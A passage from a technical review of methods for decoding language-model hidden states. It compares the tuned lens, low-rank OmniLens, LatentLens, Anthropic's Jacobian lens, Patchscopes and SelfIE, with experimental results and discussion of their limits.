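| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
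| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens beat the logit lens on seven tasks, often by a wide margin. But the baseline did at least as well as the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge. The injections clearly changed the hidden states, and detecting the change rarely required translating the states into words.

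The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens may depend on the model. When Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, the logit lens averaged at least 0.995 on the five tasks at the top of the table. They suggest that the large gap reported in 2023 was specific to Pythia. Over ten tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, the logit lens averaged 0.920 and the tuned lens 0.898. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a trained lens did better than the logit lens on some knowledge questions. It scored 0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy and 0.67 against 0.56 on SciQ, though with only 200 examples per task.

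### Lenses for a 70-billion-parameter model

Full translators need a lot of memory in large models. LLaMA-3.3-70B has hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so a single translator has about 67 million adjustable values. In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues presented OmniLens, a version that needs less memory. They attached it at 482 places in this model, with six in each of the 80 layers, covering the residual stream and the attention and MLP modules, and two outside the layers. Full translators at all these places would have about 32 billion values, and the data that the optimiser keeps during training would take 388 GB, roughly ten times the memory of the processors they used.

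OmniLens restricts the form of the matrix instead:

A_ℓ = I + c U_ℓ V_ℓ

Here U_ℓ has d rows and r columns, V_ℓ has r rows and d columns, r is the rank, and c is a fixed scale. Each unit of rank allows one correction, which measures the state along one direction and adds a multiple of another. The France and Paris swap needs only one correction, which takes the first number minus the second, subtracts this difference from the first number and adds it to the second. For (0, 2), the difference is −2 and the result is (2, 0). At rank 64, all 482 translators together have 509 million values. Full translators at only one place per layer would have 5.4 billion.

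Training also takes a lot of compute because the loss compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Scoring only the most probable tokens in the model's final output takes less, but works poorly in early layers. On GPT-2 Small, scoring the top 512 tokens left an average divergence of 1.63 nats over the first four layers (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.02 for the full loss. Scoring the top 256 and a weighted random sample of 256 others reduced this to 1.06. The early layers evidently need training signal from tokens that have low probability in the final output.

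The evidence that rank 64 is enough comes mainly from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Pettyjohn and colleagues compared lenses of different ranks with a full tuned lens. These results are averages over the layers:

| Translator | Matrix size relative to full | Divergence from model's output (nats) | Same top token as full lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 57.0% |
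| Rank 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 70.3% |
| Rank 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 79.3% |
| Full | 100% | 0.543 | 100% |

The rank-64 lens agreed with the full lens on the top token 88.8% of the time in the last layer but only 56.7% in the first. In a grid of top tokens, more than four in ten first-layer cells would differ between the two lenses. The full lens itself matched the model's output worst in the earliest layers, so it is a doubtful standard for judging the rank-64 lens there.

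Nobody has made the same comparison on the 70-billion-parameter model, because the team could not train full translators for it. They also ran eight training steps on the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, which showed that the software works at that scale. They note that this run did not test whether the resulting lens would be useful.

### Different translators with nearly the same predictions

The rank-384 lens has as many adjustable values as the full lens and matches the model's output about equally well, but their top tokens differ about a fifth of the time. Their matrices may differ much more than their predictions. Pettyjohn and colleagues took the difference between each of the full lens's matrices and the identity, and replaced it with its best rank-64 approximation. This kept 59% of the difference, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and raised the final-layer divergence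 by 54%. A lens trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full lens's divergence. Training at low rank had therefore found a different translator that predicted almost as well, rather than a compressed copy of the full lens's translator.

A translator only has to be right on the states the model produces, and only about differences that the output stage preserves. Suppose the layer in the toy model always stores its information in the second number and leaves the first at zero. The first column of the matrix is then always multiplied by zero, so its entries can be anything. A matrix with rows (5, 1) and (−3, 0) works as well as the swap, since it also takes (0, 2) to (2, 0), and we could not distinguish the two by running the model on more text.

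A close fit therefore supports only the conclusion that a simple correction of these states can approximate the model's output. It does not show that the learned matrix is the change of coordinates the model's own layers perform. Anyone who inspects the matrix for clues about the model sees one of many solutions, and the starting values, the rank and the loss all influence which one training finds.

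This choice also affects some conclusions drawn from the readings. Prediction depth is the layer after which a lens's top token stops changing, and researchers use it to estimate when a model's answer becomes fixed. Belrose and colleagues found that examples with greater prediction depth tended to be learned later in training. But Pettyjohn and colleagues found that on LLaMA-3-8B, the prediction depth from their low-rank lenses was within one layer of the full lens's on only 31% to 38% of examples. The full lens's estimate was four to five layers earlier on average. A claim that a model's answer is fixed at layer 15, for example, should be supported by the same result from a second lens.

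Results can also depend on the random seed. The same team used lenses to decide where in LLaMA-3-8B to add information that the model had failed to recall in two-step questions. Across three training runs, the full lens pointed to layers 22, 24 and 31, while a rank-64 lens pointed to layer 18 or 19 each time. Coarser findings depended less on the seed. When the team looked for the attention unit whose output contained the most toxic vocabulary, three kinds of lens, each trained with three seeds, all identified the same one.

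A stable reading can still be a poor guide to what affects the output. On LLaMA-3-8B, the researchers compared how much toxic vocabulary the lenses showed at each of the six kinds of location with how far toxicity fell when they altered the states there. The rank correlation was −0.43, though it rests on only six kinds of location. The outputs of the MLP modules showed the least toxic vocabulary, but altering them reduced toxicity the most, by 34%. Altering the inputs to those modules, which showed a lot of toxic vocabulary, made the model's text more toxic.

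### A test on images

The tuned lens gives a better reading only if the model's final output is a good guide to what the user wants to know. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested it on vision-language models, where this is doubtful. In these models, an image encoder turns patches of a picture into vectors, which a small network passes to a language model as visual tokens. The researchers wanted to know what the hidden state at each visual token encodes about its patch.

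LatentLens needs no training. It stores the hidden states of words from about three million image captions and describes a visual token by the words whose states are most similar to the token's. To compare it with other methods, its developers gave GPT-5 the image and the top five words from each lens, and counted a token as interpretable if at least one word related to the patch or the rest of the image. GPT-5's judgments matched those of human annotators in 84% of cases.

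They trained the tuned lens's translators on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images. They used the three pairs of language model and image encoder on which the logit lens had done worst, and the one on which it had done best. The table shows the percentage of visual tokens that were interpretable, averaged over layers.

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
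|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

Training raised the score by 1.8 points on one pair and lowered it on the other three. On OLMo and CLIP, the tuned lens improved scores at the early layers, but between layers 24 and 31 it scored 31 to 44 points below the logit lens. This happened even though the translators started at the identity and training penalized them for moving away from it.

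The choice of target may explain much of the failure. Krojer and colleagues trained the connecting network only on the words of the caption and left the language model unchanged. This training did not require the output at an image position to describe the patch there. Where the picture contained text, the logit lens often gave a plausible next word instead of the word shown, such as "potato" on the patch for "couch". A translator fitted to this output could reproduce it well and still do little to describe the image.

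Poor training could also be the cause, particularly of the collapse in late layers, since the original recipe used nearly 60 times as many tokens. Krojer and colleagues scored the lenses by how interpretable their words were, not by how closely their predictions matched the final output, so both explanations remain possible.

### The model's output or the truth as the target

One could instead train a lens to predict the text's actual next token. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's own output as the target because it does not reward the translator for learning more than the model has learned. They wanted to avoid a problem that Hewitt and Liang found in probes, which can learn a task from the labels.

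Suppose a hidden state records both that the sky is cloudy and whether it is the rainy season, but the later layers use only the cloudiness. The model gives "rain" a probability of 60% in both seasons. In the texts, which are split equally between the seasons, "rain" follows 90% of the time in the rainy season and 30% of the time otherwise. A lens fitted to the model's output will learn to give 60% in both seasons, while a lens fitted to the words that actually follow will learn to give 90% or 30%, depending on the season. The second lens makes better forecasts, but they would wrongly suggest that the model uses the season to predict.

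Something similar may happen in real models. For ordinary text, we know which token came next but not the true probabilities of the possible next tokens. Balcells and colleagues could calculate these probabilities exactly because their models read strings of letters generated by artificial random processes. They fitted a tuned lens at each layer to the true probabilities. For most combinations of model and process, the lens came closer to them than the model's final output did. Qwen3.5-9B's final output left room for improvement, since it was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The lens's error rose and fell across the layers with the error of the probes for the ideal observer's beliefs.

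Balcells and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain useful information that the output reflects imperfectly. This is plausible, but some of the improvement could come from the lens. A translator fitted to the truth can learn regularities of the process from its training data, such as that only two or three letters ever occur, and use them to correct errors in the output without finding anything new in the state. Fitting the same lens to states from a model with random weights would help to show how much the lens can learn by itself. Even if the lens forecasts better than the output, the model may still use some of the extra information, since their interventions showed that its predictions depend on the part of the state that encodes these beliefs.

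Training a lens to predict the truth is therefore better for finding out what one could predict from a state, while training it to match the model's final output is better for finding out what the model is likely to say. Neither method shows that the model uses what the lens finds. Training on the final output also rewards the lens for predicting conclusions that the model reaches only in later layers.

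## What a state holds now and what it leads to later

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve the fact that spiders have eight legs. At some middle layer, the hidden state may contain "spider" but nothing yet about the number. Later layers will almost always turn that state into "8", so "8" is an excellent prediction of the model's output, but only "spider" describes what the state contains at that layer.

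Training a tuned lens to match the model's final output favours "8" over "spider". The model gives "spider" a low probability as the next word, so the training penalises a lens that shows it. If the answer can be predicted from the state, the translator can learn to map the state's representation of the spider directly to "8". Someone checking whether the model identified the animal first would then see "8" instead of "spider".

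### When a derivative and a fitted line disagree

Suppose a state has two numbers, the strength of "France" and the strength of "Paris". At a middle layer, France is 0 or 1 equally often, and Paris is always 0. A later layer keeps France unchanged and adds 1 to Paris whenever France exceeds 0.5. The final state is therefore (0, 0) or (1, 1).

Suppose we fit a linear map from the middle states to the final ones by least squares. This is simpler than training a tuned lens, which compares probabilities, but it also favors maps that predict the final states. The final Paris value matches the middle France value, whether that is 0 or 1, so the best line has a slope of 1. The fitted map therefore turns the state (1, 0) into (1, 1), which indicates both France and Paris although the original state contains only France.

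The derivative measures how much the final state changes when France changes by a tiny amount. Raising France from 1 to 1.01 adds 0.01 to France in the final state but leaves Paris at 1, because France was already above the threshold. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 leaves Paris at 0. At both points, the derivative is 1 for France and 0 for Paris, so interpreting (1, 0) with the derivative gives France alone.

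*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited for the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, makes this argument in general terms, saying that regression picks up whatever tends to follow from a concept, whereas a tiny change doesn't set off new computation in the later layers.

The argument holds only if the later layer is nonlinear. If the layer added the strength of France to Paris, the derivative for Paris would be 1 everywhere, and a readout based on that derivative would return Paris too.

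It also depends on where the states lie. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that when hidden states follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the average derivative equals the least-squares slope, even if the later layers are nonlinear:

E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f is the computation that the later layers perform. The result follows from a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein and requires f to be reasonably smooth. In the example, suppose France's strength is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the sudden jump is replaced by a very steep ramp. Some states now lie on the ramp, where a tiny increase in France adds a lot to Paris. The average derivative for Paris over all states is about 0.8, and so is the regression slope, so both methods now give Paris.

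The average derivative avoids skipping ahead only if the later layers are nonlinear and the states are not Gaussian, for example when few states lie near a threshold. Yan and colleagues treat the difference between the average derivative and the regression slope as an error in the Jacobian lens, but without that difference the lens would skip ahead as regression does.

### How the Jacobian lens works

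Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they compute one matrix:

J_ℓ = E over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ]

The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a d-by-d table of derivatives. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state at position t′ per unit of change in one number of the earlier state at position t. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives when a network is trained, supplies these values. Gurnee and colleagues average them over starting positions, over the same and all later positions, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout then multiplies the state by this matrix and applies the model's usual output step:

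JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates a state's general tendency to make the model output a word from its effect in one particular text. Suppose strengthening "France" raises the model's score for "Paris" only when the text calls for a capital, which happens in one prompt out of 100. The average derivative for "Paris" is then a hundredth of its value in that prompt. A single average may still be too coarse. A later variant in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) groups each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each cluster, and combines the results with learned weights.

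Averaging over later positions lets the lens show concepts that the model may use further on. According to the review, in "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already recalls basketball at "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that predicts only the next token would probably not show it there.

A word therefore ranks high in the Jacobian lens if, on average across texts, the state pushes the model towards outputting it now or later. The lens measures the state's effect on the output, and inferring from this effect that the state contains the concept can fail. In the toy example, suppose the later layer also erased France after using it to add Paris. The derivative with respect to France would then be zero at both points, and the lens would show neither word even though the state held France.

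### Finding known intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one prompt with "red", the model had to identify Mars as an intermediate step. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before 58% of the way through the model's layers it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

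They then assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the intermediate step, always a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position, recorded whether the step appeared among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results over a range of k.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets and the tuned lens lowest. The scores are generous because a hit at any layer counts, but this rule applied to all three lenses. On the word-association and poetry sets, the tuned lens had almost no hits. The next token at the chosen position in those sets was a full stop or a line break, which a next-token lens should predict. These two sets show that the tuned lens has a different target, but they provide little evidence of how well it reads a state.

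When Gurnee and colleagues scored the lenses on how closely they matched the model's final output, the order was almost reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. Matching the output is the usual test of a lens, but using it here would have meant choosing the tuned lens, which was worst at finding intermediate steps.

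The comparison also showed that the tuned lens's learned matrix was close to the identity in the first third of the model. Without its learned offset, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings there as the logit lens. Its better predictions at these depths therefore came from the offset, which is the same for every input text.

### How much comes from later tokens

Gurnee and colleagues tested several variations on the method:

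- taking the derivative of the final layer's state or of the state one layer earlier, which is their default for Sonnet 4.5 because the last layer sometimes added noise
- holding attention patterns fixed while computing derivatives
- counting effects only at the current position, or only at later ones
- combining prompts by the median instead of the mean

The reported results were fairly consistent. Stopping one layer early and using the mean was slightly better for finding intermediate steps, and fixing the attention patterns sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output. Ten prompts were enough to beat both other lenses, and more data improved the results modestly.

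In the same results, versions restricted to the current position do only mildly better than the logit lens, and the review attributes the rest of the unrestricted version's lead to later tokens. But the scores may understate the restricted version. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at the readings themselves, they found it better than the logit lens in earlier layers. A score that accepts any layer would miss this advantage, because an intermediate step that appears early is likely to remain in later layers, where the logit lens can find it too.

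Most of the measured gain over the logit lens therefore comes from accounting for later tokens rather than from correcting coordinates. The current-position version did better than the logit lens, which did better than the tuned lens. None of these three accounts for anything beyond the next token, so their ranking supports the view that training on the final output does harm. A tuned lens trained to predict later tokens as well would be a useful comparison.

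The average covers all later positions, but a few of them dominate it. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly the state at each position affects the final state at each later one. The strongest effects fell into two groups: those on the same position or its close neighbours, and those involving a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Building the lens from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made it considerably better at finding intermediate concepts. They also tried to separate the two groups by keeping or removing the same-position effects, but the lens's ability to predict nearby tokens and to find concepts improved or worsened together.

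### Swapping the intermediate step

The Jacobian lens associates each token with a direction in the hidden state. To test whether the model uses the concepts in a readout, Gurnee and colleagues measured the state along two of these directions, swapped the two values and left the rest of the state unchanged.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, on the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. In another test, Claude silently chose soccer when asked to think of a sport, and swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it name rugby. The spider result is stronger evidence because the model had to use the swapped concept in a further step to get from "ant" to 6. The lens's directions are built from effects on what the model says, so pushing a state towards "Rugby" ought to make that word more likely.

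Swapping "France" for "China" likewise changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and Yuan. But in the systematic version of this test, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength, according to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept's direction had not been strongly active, so the model may have been using another representation of the concept.

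On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's directions. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions in all three sizes of Claude tested.

The review discusses a simpler explanation for some of these results. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could combine a general direction for Frenchness with a direction for capital cities and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. If so, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well. But in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step worked significantly better than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation.

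### Results on other models

The reviewer, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to replicate the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They built the lens from 25 prompts and had to write new test sets suited to the model's abilities.

| Type of prompt | Jacobian lens's margin over logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | Modest | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
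| Word associations | Modest | Low scores, but the reviewer counts it as a success |
| Multilingual | Substantial | Replicated |
| Arithmetic | Substantial | Failed |
| Poetry | Substantial | Failed |
| Typing errors | Substantial | Replicated |

The reviewer suggests that the arithmetic and poetry tests may have failed because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model was weaker. The association test was very hard because it allowed only one correct word per prompt, and related words ranked well above others. The multi-step fact pairs may have been too easy because the country and its capital were linearly related, as in the champagne example. These explanations are reasonable, but only two of the six sets were clear successes. The reviewer still considers the core claims replicated, partly because of other experiments. In one of these, swapping a concept had a weak but positive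 effect on what Qwen reported thinking of.

Smaller tests on other models also favour the Jacobian lens, though not by much. *J-Space* applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer open model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searches Minerva-7B for suppressed answers. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens finds 25 and the logit lens finds 21. The gap is smaller at other depths, and the extra findings are an improvement only if they are correct.

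In an informal test on GPT-2, however, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Building the Jacobian lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. The next-token result agrees with the original paper, where the Jacobian lens was the worst at this task. But the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, where its average over later positions should have helped.

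The GPT-2 test didn't check for known intermediate steps, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens could find them in that model. Also, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result shows that the Jacobian lens isn't better than the logit lens for every purpose and model.

### Missing concepts and misleading words

Because the Jacobian lens ranks single tokens, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. The list also doesn't show how its words are related. If it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader can't tell from the list whether the model has connected the number to the spider's legs.

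The lens's output depends on which tokens are in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. The review reports that some of these, which mean roughly "what does this mean", appear on ambiguous text such as lines of poetry and crossword clues. Pushing the state away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, though the reviewer chose the prompts by hand. The tokens also appeared on gibberish, so they may simply indicate confusion. If a model with an English vocabulary held the same concept, the lens would have no single token for it.

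Nobody yet knows why readings from the first third of the model are noisy. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early states may contain little that the model could put into words, or that the average derivative is a poor approximation over so many remaining layers. Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B support the second explanation, since the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian states were both larger in earlier layers. Early states may still contain little that the model could put into words, because an inaccurate lens would give noisy readings either way.

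Even in the middle layers, some of the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens, and they cannot tell whether such words are noise, parts of concepts that have no token of their own, or real content that people fail to recognise. The reviewer expects many false positives, both from the method and from how people interpret it, and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

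A word's absence from the lens's top words is also weak evidence that the state lacks the concept. Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states using up to about 25 of the lens's directions at a time, and these approximations accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the states. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, Claude correctly chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear among the lens's top words. When Claude was asked for the part of speech instead, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

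Swaps gave a similar result. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it evidently also held the language in a form that the swap did not change.

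## Patchscopes, in which a model describes a hidden state

A lens's ranked list of words doesn't show how the words are related, but a language model can express such relations in sentences. Patchscopes therefore inserts a hidden state into a prompt, in place of an ordinary token's state, and has a model continue the text. This normally requires no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents the method as a general framework that includes the logit lens and the tuned lens as special cases.

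### The parts of a Patchscope

Four settings pick out the state to explain: a source model, a source prompt, a layer ℓ and a token position i. Four more determine where it goes: a reading model, a reading prompt, a layer ℓ* and a position i*. (The paper calls the receiving side the "target", but most later work uses "target model" for the model under study.) An optional mapping f converts the state on the way. The procedure has four steps:

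1. Run the source model on the source prompt and copy the state at layer ℓ and position i.
2. Apply f, which by default leaves the state unchanged.
3. Run the reading model on the reading prompt up to layer ℓ*.
4. Overwrite the state at position i* with the copied one, then run the remaining layers and generate text.

After the move, the reading model has no access to the rest of the source prompt, so anything specific to that text has to come through the state. But the remaining layers can add knowledge that was not in the state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that one can decode the information from the state with the help of those layers, not that the state stores all of it.

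The simplest reading prompt makes the model repeat a token. In the prompt "lamp → lamp; seven → seven; ?", Patchscopes overwrites the state at the question mark with the state at "CEO" from another text. If the state still encodes that word, the model should continue the pattern with "CEO".

Another prompt elicits a description by listing three subjects with short descriptions, the first being "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and the others covering Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ending with a bare "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the state at "x" with the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", using Vicuna 13B as both source and reading model. With states from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 4 it described a title held by female sovereigns, with layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with layer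 6 Diana herself. The last token's state seems to incorporate more of the name at higher layers.

A ranked list of tokens might have contained "Wales", "princess" and "wife", but it could not have shown that layer 5 represented the title but not the person. Free text can also give names that span several tokens. The user can ask about a chosen property without collecting labels for it or fixing the possible answers in advance.

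### How the lenses fit in

If the reading layer is the last one, the state goes straight to the output stage, so the reading prompt makes no difference. The result is the logit lens if no mapping is applied to the state, or the tuned lens if the mapping is a learned matrix and offset.

| Method | Mapping f | Reading layer | Reading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Last | Irrelevant |
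| Tuned lens | Learned matrix and offset | Last | Irrelevant |
| Token identity | None | Same as source layer | Repeated tokens |
| Attribute extraction | None | Every layer in turn | A phrase such as "The largest city in x" |
| Entity description | None within one model | Same as source layer | Subjects with descriptions, then "x" |

The framework also covers some experiments that alter states without decoding them. For example, researchers can set f to zero to block information at chosen layers and see whether the output changes.

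### The original experiments

The first experiment tested how early in a model's layers one can recover its next-token prediction. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used 2,000 test passages and four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They moved each passage's final state into a token-identity prompt at the same layer and checked whether the top token matched the model's original prediction. From layer 10 upwards, this worked better than the logit lens or a tuned lens in all four models, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. Five random sets of example tokens gave similar results on LLaMA2 13B.

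The tuned lens in this comparison was weak. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted it by least squares to 10,000 pairs of states, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on about 65 million tokens to match output probabilities. The Patchscope also ran the state through all the model's remaining layers, which both lenses skip. The Patchscope's success at layer 15 therefore shows that the state leads to the prediction even without its context. The prediction may appear only in later layers, as "8" does in the spider example.

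The second experiment compared Patchscopes with trained probes on facts and common sense, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers took the state at the last token of a subject such as "United States" from Wikipedia text and inserted it into a phrase such as "The largest city in x". These are some of the results, averaged over source layers:

| Property | Trained probe (%) | Patchscope (%) |
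|---|---|---|
| Company's chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Substance's phase | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Object's category | 65.6 | 54.8 |

Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks and significantly worse on one, identifying the object's category. But half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little for training a probe. A probe can also only give answers that occur in its training data, which severely limits it on tasks like naming a company's chief executive, where nearly every company has a different answer. The scoring also favored Patchscopes, because the probe gave one answer per state, while the Patchscope gave one for each reading layer and was marked correct if any of them contained the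 right words.

The researchers also kept only facts that GPT-J could already complete from a written prompt. Once the reading model had recovered the subject's name from the state, it could have supplied the rest from memory. A text-only baseline later did as well on similar questions. The experiment shows that the state identifies its subject well enough for the model to answer, but not that the state already contained the currency or the chief executive.

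The third experiment applied the entity-description prompt to 400 subjects, half popular and half obscure, and compared the output with Wikipedia's descriptions. The similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Descriptions of obscure subjects were much less accurate.

The fall probably comes from the method. When the reading layer is later, the layers below it have already processed the "x", and the model can still attend to those earlier states as it writes. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described a hotel company at layer 4 and the socialite at layers 5 and 6, but from layer 7 it wrote about placeholders and variables. Taken literally, these later descriptions would mean that the source model's hidden states no longer encoded Paris Hilton.

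The earliest layers can also mislead. For "Will Smith", Vicuna's first-layer output began with "sonian" and described the museum complex in Washington, while Pythia 12B completed "Smith" as "Smith & Wesson", the gun maker. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the models give different weights to possible entities. A simpler explanation is that the first-layer state held little more than the token "Smith", and each reading model completed it with a familiar name.

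The original work also used a larger model to describe a smaller one's hidden states, with a learned linear mapping between the two models. Only this part of the work needed training. Vicuna 13B generally described Vicuna 7B's states better than Vicuna 7B did itself. Pythia showed no such benefit, since its 6.9-billion-parameter version already gave better descriptions than the 12-billion one.

A larger reading model may do better simply because it has learned more about the subjects. Li and colleagues tried the entity-description prompt on states from their copy of Llama trained on invented people. When ordinary Llama read these states, it got 2% to 3% of the attributes right, no better than when it read its own. When the trained copy read them, accuracy was between 19% and 35% over the first ten layers.

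The researchers tried to repair multi-step reasoning in the last experiment. In the query "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", the state at the end should identify Microsoft. They copied that state back to the word just before "the company", so that the model could complete "The current CEO of" with Microsoft in place. They used the 46 of 1,104 such queries for which Vicuna 13B could answer both steps separately. Accuracy was 19.57% without help, 35.71% when the model was told to think step by step, and 50% with the Patchscope.

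The Patchscope's advantage is hard to judge. A query passed if any pair of source and reading layers worked, and Vicuna 13B's 40 layers allow up to 1,600 pairs. The step-by-step baseline got one attempt of 20 tokens, barely enough to begin reasoning. The Patchscope also relied on the researchers knowing where the first step ended. They call the result a proof of concept, which is fair because it shows that a suitable rerouting often exists but not how to find it for a new query.

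### SelfIE

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) introduced a similar method at about the same time. SelfIE always uses the same model as source and reader, and its prompt treats the state as a message to summarise. In most experiments, Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, overwrote five placeholder tokens at layer 3 with the same state, and started the model's reply with a promise to summarise the message.

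They also added a check on each word of the description. Because a language model tends to keep writing, a state that holds only "Mount Everest" may produce a sentence about tourism. SelfIE scores each word by how much the state raises its probability:

relevance = P(word | prompt, earlier words, state) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the state and 0.01 without it, its relevance is 0.59. The word "attraction", after "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", might have a probability of 0.90 either way and score zero. Scoring words this way removes padding, but not facts that the reading model adds. If a state identifies only Australia and the model answers "Canberra", the answer scores high because it depends heavily on the state, even though the model supplied the capital itself.

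To test SelfIE, Chen and colleagues generated short text-game stories and asked which of two conditions an object was in at the end. SelfIE was right about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples had similar accuracy. Smaller models did worse, largely because they didn't follow the instruction. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 failed to choose either option in 27% of its replies, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. When these replies were excluded, the accuracies were similar, so a hidden state can hold the information and still get a bad description because the model reading it is weak.

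An intervention by Chen and colleagues provided stronger evidence. They told the model to value humans above aliens, then edited one layer to produce a state that SelfIE described in terms of equality. The edited model treated humans and aliens equally in 96 of 100 new scenarios, compared with only one when the edit used randomly chosen states. The state evidently affected the model's answers in the way SelfIE's description suggested.

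### How the user's choices can supply the answer

The user of a Patchscope chooses the prompt's wording, the layers, the strength of the inserted state and the rule for counting successes. Each of these choices can introduce content that the state lacks.

The prompt's wording has the most obvious effect. Li and colleagues took a state from a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin and inserted it into several versions of a question about currency. "The official currency of x" produced the dirham of the United Arab Emirates, "The monetary unit of x" produced a peso, and a direct question produced the Dominican peso. These answers are all about money, but that could come from the prompt, and none of them mentions New Zealand. A user who saw only the first answer might have concluded that the source model had confused two countries.

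Four harmless rewordings lowered the accuracy of Patchscopes on states from layer 15 by an average of 0.014 across six kinds of question. The drop is small partly because accuracy at that layer was only about 0.1 before the rewordings.

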